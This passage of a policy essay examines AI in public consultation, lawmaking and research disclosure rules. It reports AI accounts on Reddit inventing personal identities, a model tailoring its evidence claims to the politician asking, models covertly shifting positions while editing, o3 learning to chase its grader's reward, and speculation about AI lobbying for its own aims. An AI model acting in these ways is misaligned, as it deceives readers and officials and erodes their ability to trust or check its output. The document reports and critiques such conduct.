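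The headline of GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, goes beyond the evidence in claiming both that the comments were AI-generated and that they swayed the decision. The article itself says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, though the company offers it to clients. Some campaigners don't believe the denial.

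There is better evidence that some of the comments were not genuine. Agency staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false. But the agency also received messages under different names from a single CiviClick address, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Putting people's names to letters they haven't seen is wrong whether or not an AI wrote the letters.

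The effect on the vote is uncertain too. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, said they made a "massive difference". But Klink said so in a sponsored article, and consultants benefit from seeming effective. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban on gas appliances in court. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails could have been decisive, but nobody can show that they were. In March 2026 state lawmakers backed a call for the attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), a press release from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules.

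A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent the local air district at least 85 letters that seemed to come from worried residents. The Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, paid the company. The district's staff then recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. Here too, the company's use of AI doesn't establish that an AI wrote the letters.

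Some evidence suggests that AI comments are still uncommon. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes running all the comments from two recent FCC proceedings through an AI detector, which flagged very few. One of the proceedings had only 61 comments, though, and a technical matter like that is a less likely target for a campaign than people's water heaters. (The post itself opens by declaring that Claude wrote all of it from a researcher's prompts.)

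Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such screening would wrongly exclude citizens who struggle with dense policy documents and use AI to comment on them. Arsenault and Kreps (2026) suggest in *Whose voice counts?* that AI could help these citizens, though they add that well-organised groups may gain more from it. An agency would do better to confirm that the named senders exist and meant what they sent. It could then use polls and public meetings to learn how many people agree, and read the comments for their arguments.

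### When real people use the same model

Many comments can reflect one model's tendencies even if every sender is genuine. If a thousand residents each ask the same chatbot to comment on a rule, much of what they submit will be what it usually writes about such rules.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) measured that tendency by asking five models to comment on 558 sets of proposed federal rules and comparing the results with real comments. The models' writing style matched that of human commenters 65 to 80% of the time, but only 18 to 30% of their claims matched a claim that a person had made. About 5% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of the human claims.

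Where a model and a person made a point about the same thing, the researchers recorded whether they took the same side. The table shows which group each model agreed with most and least:

| Commenter | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Industry (68%) | Labour unions (61%) |
| GPT-5 mini | Government bodies (65%) | Labour unions (48%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Government bodies (68%) | Labour unions (38%) |
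| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies (47%) | Labour unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |
| Other people | Individuals (86%) | Advocacy groups (71%) |

Telling the models to write as a particular kind of commenter, such as a union, didn't remove the imbalance, partly because three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with only 6% of the models' claims. Spangher and colleagues note that unions' positions are relatively unpopular with other human commenters too, but the models agreed with those positions even less.

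These models had only the proposed rule to work from. A union member who tells a chatbot which clause will get someone hurt should get a comment about that clause, so the imbalance matters most when people have no firm view and ask the AI for one. Those comments add to the count without adding much information. GPT-5's gap was only 7 points, so newer models may be more balanced.

The effect could reach the law. The researchers matched comments to provisions that an agency added to a final rule, and the agency had directly adopted wording from 26% of those comments.

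### Invented witnesses on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They told the moderators only afterward. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper was withdrawn.

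The moderators later released the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, and an AI judge chose which one to publish based on persuasiveness. The system tailored some replies to the reader's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which other models had inferred from the reader's earlier posts.

In 42.9% of the 1,532 comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or background, such as working in a particular industry. In 64.7%, it appealed to personal experience. These claims were false testimony, and readers couldn't have checked them by examining the argument. Disclosing the AI's authorship would have shown readers immediately that the claims were false, since a language model can't have had a career as a trauma counsellor.

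The experiment did little to create false agreement, however. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so people almost never saw two of the accounts support each other. All 33 accounts in the released data could easily have been sent to the same discussion, where readers would have taken them for 33 different people with their own experiences. The experiment shows that such accounts can go undetected for months, but not how much more persuasive a group of them would be.

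### A think tank written for chatbots

In less than a month in 2026, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published more than 100 unsigned articles about Israel, antisemitism and Palestinians. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that Piro, an American advertising firm, runs the institute's site on behalf of the Israeli government. Invoices show payments of $1 million for the project. An AI detector classified three of the articles as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies.

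Piro sells a service for changing how chatbots describe a client, and the site includes a file that helps language models read it. If this works, someone who asks a chatbot about the war in Gaza may receive the institute's framing as the chatbot's own answer. Asking three chatbots that draw on the same articles won't provide three independent opinions. 404 Media doesn't report any test of whether chatbots' answers have changed.

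The institute is open about its funding. Piro registered as a foreign agent, and every page names the firm as responsible. The institute says it leaves out authors' names because a finding "should stand or fall on its sources" and because the subject attracts harassment. The first reason is Rosário's argument again, and it works for a reader who checks the sources. But the articles don't link to their sources, and a person who gets a claim from a chatbot may never see the page with Piro's name on it.

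One of the articles itself argues that sources should be independent. It dismisses six documents from five organisations about starvation in Gaza as "a count of assertions", because each organisation had assembled and assessed material in the same way. Whether that criticism is fair depends on whether the organisations gathered their own evidence. If they did, their agreement counts for something despite their similar methods. The same principle applies more strongly to a hundred articles from one advertising firm.

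### Officials who think with chatbots

One model's framing can reach many decisions without anyone planning a campaign. AlgorithmWatch, a group in Germany and Switzerland that campaigns for accountable uses of algorithms, is concerned about officials who use chatbots to develop their ideas. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one to two hours a day with Claude, giving it unstructured thoughts, asking for structure and a few more ideas, and repeating this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he hadn't used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be sincere if the ministry counts these sessions as private thinking, but the thoughts presumably still influence the ministry.

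AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* warns that officials who ask similar questions may get similar answers and mistake this for a consensus. It also describes small tests of how a model's answers vary. In one, a policy analyst asked for help with two emails about regulating AI, from the offices of a centre-left and a centre-right politician. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that it favoured caution, each time with medium confidence.

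AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the emails also expressed opposite worries about regulation, so the model may have responded to those. Either way, an answer that changes with the person asking gives an official no evidence about regulation. The group says the pattern wasn't universal and that its tests don't show how common it is.

This kind of flattery would tend to keep officials' views different and make each official more confident, whereas a model's habitual framing would make their views more alike. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of their own view officials put in the prompt. Nobody outside government can measure this without seeing the prompts, and few governments release them.

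### Changes that come with editing

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI asked only to improve a text's wording also changes the text's position. They gave nine models from five developers texts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve each text's voice and meaning. They then used classifiers to score each text's position from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edits.

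The models shifted the texts in mostly similar directions. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions they favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against. More emphatic wording alone wouldn't explain this, since it should strengthen each text's existing position. Asking a model for its opinion wouldn't reliably reveal these shifts, since the models expressed positive views of atheism when asked directly but tended to shift posts against it when editing.

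The researchers then modelled what happens when people keep reading each other's edited posts. Each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view, with weight λ, and the opinions they see others express. The AI replaces an opinion x with mx + (1 − m)ν, which moves it towards a fixed point ν, as if everyone had the same "invisible neighbor". If everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn and has equal influence, then:

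final shift in average opinion = shift from one edit × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion is 0.5, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9. One edit then moves the average by 0.03. If λ is 0.3, the final shift is 1.9 times as large, or about 0.057, because people absorb the edited opinions and the AI then edits what they write next. In simulations on real social networks with 60% of people using the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of one edit.

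The shift from editing was measured, but its spread was only simulated. Real users don't put every post through the same model, and they can reject a version that misstates their view. Still, these results suggest that even an edit, which doesn't count as AI authorship, can slightly change the substance without the person noticing.

### An AI with aims of its own

An AI could also pursue its own aims through people who believe the ideas are theirs. The legal researcher John Nay considered a version of this worry in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists* in January 2023. He asked GPT-3.5 whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. The model was right 75.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 70.9% from always answering no, but well above the previous version's 52.2%.

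The model also drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. In Nay's example letter, a drug company supports a bill requiring the government to negotiate drug prices. A drug company might well oppose such a bill, so a lobbyist who sent the letter unread could have argued against the client's interests.

Nay mentioned the danger of AI systems that seek power and lobby for it, but was more concerned that people would check less and less of what the AI recommended, and that the law would gradually stop reflecting what citizens want, even if the AI had no goals. This would be especially awkward for rules about AI, because AI systems would be influencing the law meant to restrain them.

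Schneier and Sanders similarly feared an AI that finds ways to follow the rules of lawmaking while defeating their purpose. But they concluded that the real threat was the people using it, since the systems were "just tools directed by people". They therefore recommended limits on political donations and disclosure of all self-interested lobbying, whether AI-assisted or not. Those measures would help with the air-quality campaigns, but not with an AI pursuing an aim that no person holds. "Tools" is also a less complete description now that AI agents can work for days without human help, although an agent that works alone on a task someone else set doesn't necessarily have an aim of its own.

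This worry would come true only if a model had a consistent aim that affected its advice on many subjects, and people adopted enough of that advice without noticing. The editing experiments support the second condition, because they found a consistent lean even when the models were told to preserve meaning. The evidence for the first is much weaker. OpenAI's o3 model learned during training to pursue what its grader rewarded, but that aim concerned scores rather than laws. Neither Nay nor Schneier and Sanders report a case of an AI promoting a policy for its own ends. The lean in the editing experiments could also arise without such an aim, since Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models may resemble each other because they trained on much the same text.

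A company can bias its model, on purpose or by accident. When the researchers recreated a feature that uses the Grok model to explain posts on X, its explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced this to one line about challenging mainstream narratives in X's instructions, which people reading the explanations wouldn't have seen.

A model's bias, whatever its origin, would be hard to detect in a single proposal, because each suggestion could be defensible. Suppose 50 cities adopt a 30-day deadline for replacing stolen meters. If council records showed that the clause came from the same model, a researcher could compare that model's suggestions and look for a pattern. Without those records, the 50 councils would seem to have reached the same good idea separately, and another council might copy it for that reason.

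### What people filter out

The usual reply is that people decide what to adopt. Rosário read and liked the two provisions he hadn't asked for, and committees, voters and courts can reject what a sponsor accepts. No AI in these cases could pass a law, and an outlandish suggestion would probably be rejected at the first reading.

An official's review of a chatbot's suggestions works well against ones that look wrong, but less well against a selection that leans one way. If seven of the chatbot's ten ideas favour industry and the official accepts half of those and half of the rest, 70% of the accepted ideas still favour industry. To end up with equal numbers, the official would have to accept the other ideas at more than twice the rate, which is unlikely unless the official has noticed the lean.

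Firm opinions do limit the final shift. In the model of edited posts, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces it from 1.9 times the effect of one edit to about 0.6 times. Officials have also long taken ideas from newspapers, party researchers and lobbyists, and have learned roughly which way each leans. They could learn this about chatbots too, if they knew when a chatbot had written what they were reading.

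Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems, because models from different companies have similar biases. An official who writes down their own view before opening the chatbot at least has something to compare the answer with.

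## Rules on declaring AI use in research and funding

A researcher could trace the same clause in 50 cities' laws back to one model only if somebody had recorded where it came from. Journals, conferences and research funders now have rules about AI authorship, and some of them require a record of this kind. Others ban AI authorship, or make authors show that they understand what they submitted. These approaches differ in what the author must do and in what the institution can check:

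| Kind of rule | What the author must do | What the institution can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Submit only their own ideas | How many applications someone sends, and whether the wording looks machine-written |
| Declaration | State what AI did | Whether there is a statement |
| Proof of understanding | Explain the work in person or on video | Whether the explanation is any good |

### The ban at the NIH

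Since 25 September 2025, the NIH, the main US funder of medical research, has banned applications if AI substantially developed the whole or any section. In its policy notice, the NIH (2025) stated that it won't regard such applications as the applicant's original ideas, and NIH's *Apply Responsibly* says the agency won't consider them. Applicants may still use AI in "limited aspects" to reduce their paperwork.

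The notice also limits each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year, with exceptions for training and conference grants. The main reason for both measures was the volume of applications, as the NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. At least three reviewers each write a critique of every application, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), so 40 applications need at least 120 critiques.

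The limit of six applications directly addresses the burden on reviewers, and the NIH can enforce it by counting. The ban on AI-written applications addresses that burden less well, because an application takes as much work to review whether a person or an AI wrote it. The NIH mainly wants the ban so that it funds applicants' own ideas. Its other reasons include preventing plagiarism and fabricated citations.

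It is hard to establish whether an idea is the applicant's own. The NIH says it will use the latest technology to detect AI-generated content, but detectors examine wording. They will probably miss a hypothesis that a scientist takes from a chatbot and writes up by hand, and they may flag a scientist who has their own hypothesis but lets a chatbot write the background section. The notice doesn't define "substantially developed", so a scientist who used a chatbot only for the background section can't be sure whether that broke the rule.

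If the NIH detects AI after it has awarded a grant, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which handles research misconduct. Meanwhile, it can disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. These penalties are heavy given that AI detectors are sometimes wrong.

Universities have added their own check. At the University of California, San Francisco, *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that the final application is their own original ideas and that AI didn't substantially develop any section. An applicant who broke these terms would have to sign a false statement, which is easier to punish than silence and probably harder to do. But the NIH notice doesn't ask applicants to declare the limited help it allows, so reviewers don't learn about it, and the ban gives applicants who used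 more AI than that a stronger motive to hide it.

The UCSF guidance, updated in June 2026, describes the rule as still in effect. The most visible change since then is that federal agencies, under an executive order, now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told applicants about the change in October, doesn't mention the ban.

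The limit of six hasn't kept the number of applications down. In September the NIH had more than 35,000 under review for its January 2027 round, already above the previous record of 33,640, with small-business applications still to come. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) says review panels will therefore discuss only 30 to 35% of applications in most meetings, instead of the usual half or so. It doesn't give a cause for the increase, so AI may or may not be responsible.

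The limit was unlikely to reduce the total number of applications much, because only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. Suppose that 13 out of 1,000 applicants submit ten each and the rest average 1.5. The limit would then remove 52 of about 1,610 applications, or about 3%. It prevents one person from submitting 40 applications, but not thousands of scientists from each submitting one more while staying within the limit.

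### What journals and conferences want declared

Most publishers allow AI help and require authors to declare it. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley. All 11 forbid listing an AI as an author. Help with grammar and style typically needs no declaration, but authors must declare AI-generated text, code, figures or concepts. They commonly have to name the tool, give its version where relevant, and say what they used it for and which parts of the work it affected.

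FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned authors from generating text with language models for its 2026 meeting. For 2027 it allows this if authors declare it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Authors must also declare that they used AI to generate ideas. This is the biggest difference from LessWrong, which requires labels for AI wording but not for AI ideas. FAccT's requirement to declare AI ideas would suit a decision maker better.

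People who write these rules disagree about which uses of AI must be declared. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, summarises a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini that would require a declaration only when AI use is intentional and substantial, meaning that it produces evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions or directly shapes the text. Declaring would be optional for editing, brainstorming and finding references. This would spare authors a lot of trivial paperwork, but the South African policy and both Deloitte reports went wrong in their references, so readers would want to know about AI use in finding sources more than in editing.

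Enforcement is weak under all of these policies. An editor can see whether a paper includes a statement on AI use, but usually can't tell whether it is true. Ahmetoglu and colleagues interviewed 11 academics, several of whom also review or edit papers. One said there was "no proof in any sense" that authors had declared everything. Others worried that a phrase such as "used to improve grammar" could hide much heavier use of AI.

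### Authors who declare everything

Some authors declare far more than they need to. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solves a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices.

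A few lines can tell readers where a paper's ideas came from and who checked them. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes researchers who stated that their paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They named the model, OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and the effort settings they had used. They also said that they had carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

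Other recent papers in the field give different details. The declaration in *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) lists three models and the sections each one worked on. For example, one model helped to refine an algorithm for part of a theorem, and another helped to present the analysis. A referee short of time could use that list to decide where to start. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) states in three sentences that the ideas behind two theorems came out of discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, that the model also improved the writing, and that its authors verified everything themselves.

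Declarations can also reveal that two results share a source. Scientific American describes two preprints, submitted on the same day by different researchers, that proved the same result and credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Without those credits, readers would have taken the matching results for a coincidence between independent teams. The shared source hardly matters for a theorem, but it would matter a great deal if both teams had recommended the same drug policy.

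Theorists can be this open because their readers can check the proof. If Khanna, Putterman and Song had put the same sentence in a grant application to the NIH, the agency would have refused to consider the application. How open a few theorists are is therefore a poor guide to what grant applicants will do. It is also impossible to know how many theorists used AI the same way without mentioning it.

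### What a structured form changes

Many authors have never written a declaration and don't know what to put in one. Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed an online form called DAISY (Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research) to help them. It lists six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. For each one, the author marks the level of AI support as none, low, medium or high and can add a note. Further questions cover the tools, the data the author gave them, and how people reviewed the output. The form then turns the answers into a statement that the author can edit.

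In the test, 31 academics each chose a paper they had helped to write and wrote a declaration for it unaided. They then completed the form for the same paper. The researchers scored each statement from 0 to 6, with one point for each element it contained. The unaided statements averaged 1.90 and the form's statements 4.42. The table shows how many statements contained each element:

| Element | Unaided | With the form, before editing |
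|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI use | 77% | 84% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% |
| How much | 13% | 74% |
| Authors take responsibility | 16% | 81% |

The unaided scores are surprisingly low given that the participants had just read a definition that mentioned every element except the extent of AI use. Most journals do little more than tell authors what a good declaration contains, and that evidently isn't enough.

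Some of the improvement was bound to happen, partly because the form has fields for most of what the researchers scored, including the authors' responsibility for the final content. Everyone also wrote the unaided statement first, so they had already thought about the paper once before they filled in the form. The researchers chose this order because people who had already seen the form would have remembered its questions when writing unaided.

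The scores measure completeness, and nobody checked the statements against what the authors had done. One example suggests that the form can improve accuracy too. Without the form, an author stated that ChatGPT had helped with grammar and that the authors had written all the content. After completing it, the same author stated that ChatGPT had also drafted or rewritten some of the text and generated or revised several figures or tables. The author may well have believed the first statement, although it was wrong about the most important point, who wrote the text.

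Honest authors can also forget which parts of their work came from an AI. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote and came up with ideas, sometimes with an AI. A week later, they often misremembered whether an idea or sentence was theirs or the AI's, especially if they had mixed their own work with the AI's. A grant application can take months, so a form that the applicant fills in on the last day will contain errors. Saved chat histories or notes made along the way would be more reliable.

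The DAISY form takes an estimated five to ten minutes, far less work than handing over every prompt. Participants were about as comfortable submitting its statements as their own. When choosing between versions, 15 preferred the form's statement with their own edits, 7 preferred it unedited, and 9 preferred what they had written unaided. A funder could adopt a similar form now, but should add a question about searching for literature. DAISY lacks one, and three participants had to write in that use themselves.

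### Videos and named authors at STOC

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a more demanding policy for 2027. Its programme committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The committee saw some value in such papers but worried that there would be too many, that many would be mediocre, and that their authors would be unable to answer basic questions at the conference.

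STOC lets authors and reviewers use AI and expects both to say how they used it. A ban would have excluded some very good work, as Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers done almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at the major conferences, are becoming more common. STOC requires authors to declare substantive use but exempts minor copy-editing. The committee also suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if only to say that the authors used none, which would keep the paragraph from looking like an admission of wrongdoing. The NIH, by contrast, forbids its reviewers to use AI for their critiques.

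Each author may appear on at most five submissions. All the papers are public and carry their authors' names, whereas the 2026 conference hid names from reviewers, according to STOC's *General Information*. The committee argues that authors should be willing to stand behind their work, and that naming them makes it easier to avoid conflicts of interest.

Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties they overcame. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with slides and editing, but a listed author must give the talk and appear on screen. The conference treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors don't upload a video. Reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

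That last rule is harsh. A nervous speaker, or one who struggles in English, could lose a place to someone who has a weaker theorem but presents it better. The committee has softened the rule by ignoring production quality and letting authors request exceptions. An author who doesn't understand the work could also learn a script written by a model, since viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. Even so, most people would learn something about a proof by preparing to explain it for half an hour.

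The conference won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the videos help. The limits haven't kept the conference small, though there might have been more submissions without the new rules. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee thought reasonable to expect. Reviewers don't have to watch any of the videos, and watching each one once would take at least 555 hours in total.

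STOC's limit is the same for everyone, but ICLR's depends on an author's publication record. For 2027, ICLR allows 20 papers per author, and only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. It still received about 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before, by the STOC committee's figures. The lower limit for newcomers is an easy defence against people who mass-produce papers, but it also restricts unknown researchers who have two good ideas.

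### Whether authors can defend their claims

Mirończuk, a researcher at a Polish state institute, argues on theoretical grounds for testing understanding. Declarations record which model someone used and where. They don't show whether the author can understand, justify and defend the resulting claims, which Mirończuk calls "authorial warrant". A person could complete DAISY correctly without knowing why the paper's method was the right one.

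The argument depends on a distinction between routine and cognitive delegation. Suppose an author asks a model for 50 papers on a topic. The delegation is routine if the author reads them, judges each one and searches elsewhere for what the model missed. It is cognitive if the author uses the model's list to decide which evidence counts, because the output then replaces a judgement that affects the paper's claims. In either case, the author could truthfully declare that they had used a model to find references.

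Mirończuk considers cognitive delegation acceptable if the author evaluates the result in a way that suits the task, such as testing code or opening the cited sources. The author needn't be able to produce the result from scratch. This is a sensible standard for a case like the spanning-tree paper. Its authors didn't find the main ideas, but they verified the proof and then simplified it, which is difficult to do without understanding it. Rosário wouldn't have met the standard for the 30-day deadline.

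No one person can defend the whole of a large scientific paper. Even before AI, the statistician might not have followed the chemistry. Mirończuk therefore requires each contributor to have warrant only for the claims in their own contribution. The same rule could apply to a 526-page consultancy report if it listed who could answer for each chapter.

Where an institution already asks for a declaration of responsibility, Mirończuk would have authors confirm that they followed sound practice, such as checking every citation against its source. He admits that a dishonest author could sign this as easily as anything else, and he doesn't want reviewers to guess from a declaration whether an author has warrant. He thinks live questioning without an AI would be a better test, but warns that nobody has yet shown that it works or is fair.

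Being able to defend a claim also doesn't make it true, and many scientists can give excellent reasons for hypotheses that later fail. This ability matters most in funding, because the applicant has to carry out the project and will need to know what to do when the plan goes wrong. A theorem with a machine-checked proof is the case where it matters least.

### Scoring first and opening the record afterwards

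Reviewers may mark work down if they see a declaration of AI use, but hiding the declaration prevents them from using it to find mistakes. Two-stage review is meant to avoid both problems. Reviewers first score the content without knowing who or what produced it. The institution locks those scores, then opens the provenance record and decides what further checking the proposal needs.

Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called sequential unmasking. A DNA analyst interprets the crime scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Otherwise the analyst might read an ambiguous sample as matching the suspect.

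There is good evidence that this danger is real. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had judged to match years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification, and four of the five changed their conclusion. In 2011, Dror and the biologist Greg Hampikian gave 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a real case without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded a suspect whom the original analysts, who knew about the case, had not excluded. Both experiments are small, and they support hiding misleading context more than they support any particular procedure. It is harder to measure how much sequential unmasking improves real casework, because the right answer is often unknown.

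Grant review differs from fingerprint analysis because AI authorship can affect how likely a proposal's claims are to be sound, whereas a suspect's confession has no bearing on what a fingerprint looks like. A funder therefore has to open the record of AI authorship at some point. Under the NIH's existing process, programme staff could do this after expert reviewers score the applications and before the staff use the results to propose which ones to fund.

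STOC can't easily do the same because it makes every paper public under its authors' names. Even when names are hidden, reviewers may recognise AI work, as the physicists who scored research plans usually did.

### One grant application, step by step

Suppose an applicant asks a health funder for $500,000 to test whether text-message reminders raise the share of people who get a flu vaccine from 60% to 65%. The plan calls for 1,470 people in each of two groups. This is the right size for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of five percentage points, by the usual statistical standard. Three reviewers, who see neither the applicant's name nor the record, score the application 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. That puts it on the shortlist. The funder fixes the scores and opens the record:

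| Part of the application | Who or what produced it | Who checked it | What the funder does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | The applicant | The applicant | Nothing |
| Background section | A model, from the applicant's notes | The applicant | Nothing |
| Expected rise of five points | A model, citing two earlier trials | Nobody | Reads both trials |
| Budget | A model, from the university's pay scales | The university's grants office | Checks one salary |

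Reading the two trials takes two hours. Both exist, but the larger and better one found a rise of only 2.5 points. To detect a rise that small, the study would need about 5,950 people in each group, roughly four times as many as for a five-point rise, and $500,000 won't pay for them. The reviewers had missed this because the calculation was correct for a five-point rise, and nothing in the text suggested that the applicant hadn't read the trials.

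The funder then calls the applicant and asks why five points is realistic. A good answer might settle the matter, such as that the larger trial sent its messages after the flu season had begun. If the applicant has no good answer, the panel lowers the score and records that the study is too small. If both trials had supported five points, the score would not have changed.

The procedure needs a rule that the panel may change a score for a fault it has found, but never for the record alone. An applicant with a sound proposal then loses nothing by admitting that a model wrote half of it. A careless applicant still has a reason to lie about having read the trials, but the phone call makes lying riskier. Calling 40 shortlisted applicants for 20 minutes each takes about 13 hours, which is much easier to manage than watching a video from everybody who applied.

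### Do reviewers need the origin from the start?

Some reviewers will reasonably object that they need to know whether AI wrote a proposal before they read it, so they can decide how carefully to check it. If unsound proposals by AI are better written than those by people, reviewers who check everything equally carefully will shortlist more of AI's unsound proposals. Each one displaces a sound proposal, which the funder then never reconsiders.

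A longer shortlist largely solves this. If a funder has money for 30 grants and expects a quarter of the shortlist to fail the second stage, it should shortlist 40. Leaving thorough checks until after shortlisting also saves work. At three hours each, checking 300 applications takes 900 hours, while checking 40 takes 120. Some checks, such as looking up whether each cited paper exists, are quick enough to run on every application before anyone reads it, and for those it doesn't matter whether AI wrote the application.

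The objection is harder to answer when even a thorough check won't reveal the fault. In the Stanford experiment, the AI research ideas lost their lead only after researchers tried them. A panel that changes scores only for faults it finds would ignore that evidence. It could instead subtract a fixed amount from every AI idea, but that would penalize good ideas as well as bad ones, and applicants would soon learn to leave their AI use out of the record.

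A small pilot grant is a better response when the record shows that the central idea came from a model and nobody can tell by reading the proposal whether it will work. The funder can pay for three months of work before committing to three years. Many untested ideas from people deserve the same treatment, so the record would change the panel's decision only when the panel was already in doubt.

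## Rules on declaring AI use in legislatures, government and companies

A research funder can return an application that arrives without a declaration of AI use. A parliament can't so easily return a bill from an elected member, and ministers and company directors often see a paper only after several other people have worked on it. The rules and proposals in these settings differ in who has to tell whom, and in how much force they have:

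| Setting | Who tells whom | What they tell | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-Parliamentary Union | Parliaments tell readers | That a document is AI-assisted, with the tool and version | Advice |
| French National Assembly | Staff tell members | That they used AI | Internal charter |
| Italian Chamber of Deputies | Deputies tell outside readers | AI use that significantly affected the material | Draft guidelines |
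| Newfoundland and Labrador | Suppliers tell the province | How they intend to use AI | Procurement rule |
| Fair Work Commission, Australia | Parties to a case tell the tribunal | When and how they used AI | Tribunal requirement |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations that use AI tell the public | That AI generated or altered a published text | Law, with fines |

### Members and staff of parliaments

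In December 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI that recommended small pilot projects, human oversight and transparency (IPU, 2024). Under the IPU's *Ethical principles*, parliaments that use generative AI should label AI-assisted documents with the name and version of the tool. The Porto Alegre council would have learned from such a label that GPT-3.5 had a part in the water-meter bill, but not that the model had supplied the 30-day deadline or that nobody had confirmed it with DMAE.

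The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* also advises parliaments to set rules for disclosing AI use in legislative processes. For individual members, the IPU's *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* mentions only "supporting transparent communication about AI use". An MP could do that by voting for a labelling policy without ever disclosing AI use in their own bills.

Parliaments' guidelines on AI are mostly for staff. An Inter-Parliamentary Union list has entries for Australia, Canada, the European Parliament, Italy and the UK, and only the British entry is expressly for members. That guidance, the UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members*, describes itself as "a source of advice" and doesn't bind them. According to *Human First, AI Aware*, an article on w4mp, a website for MPs' staff, Parliament allows AI but expects members and their staff to take responsibility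 for whatever they produce with it.

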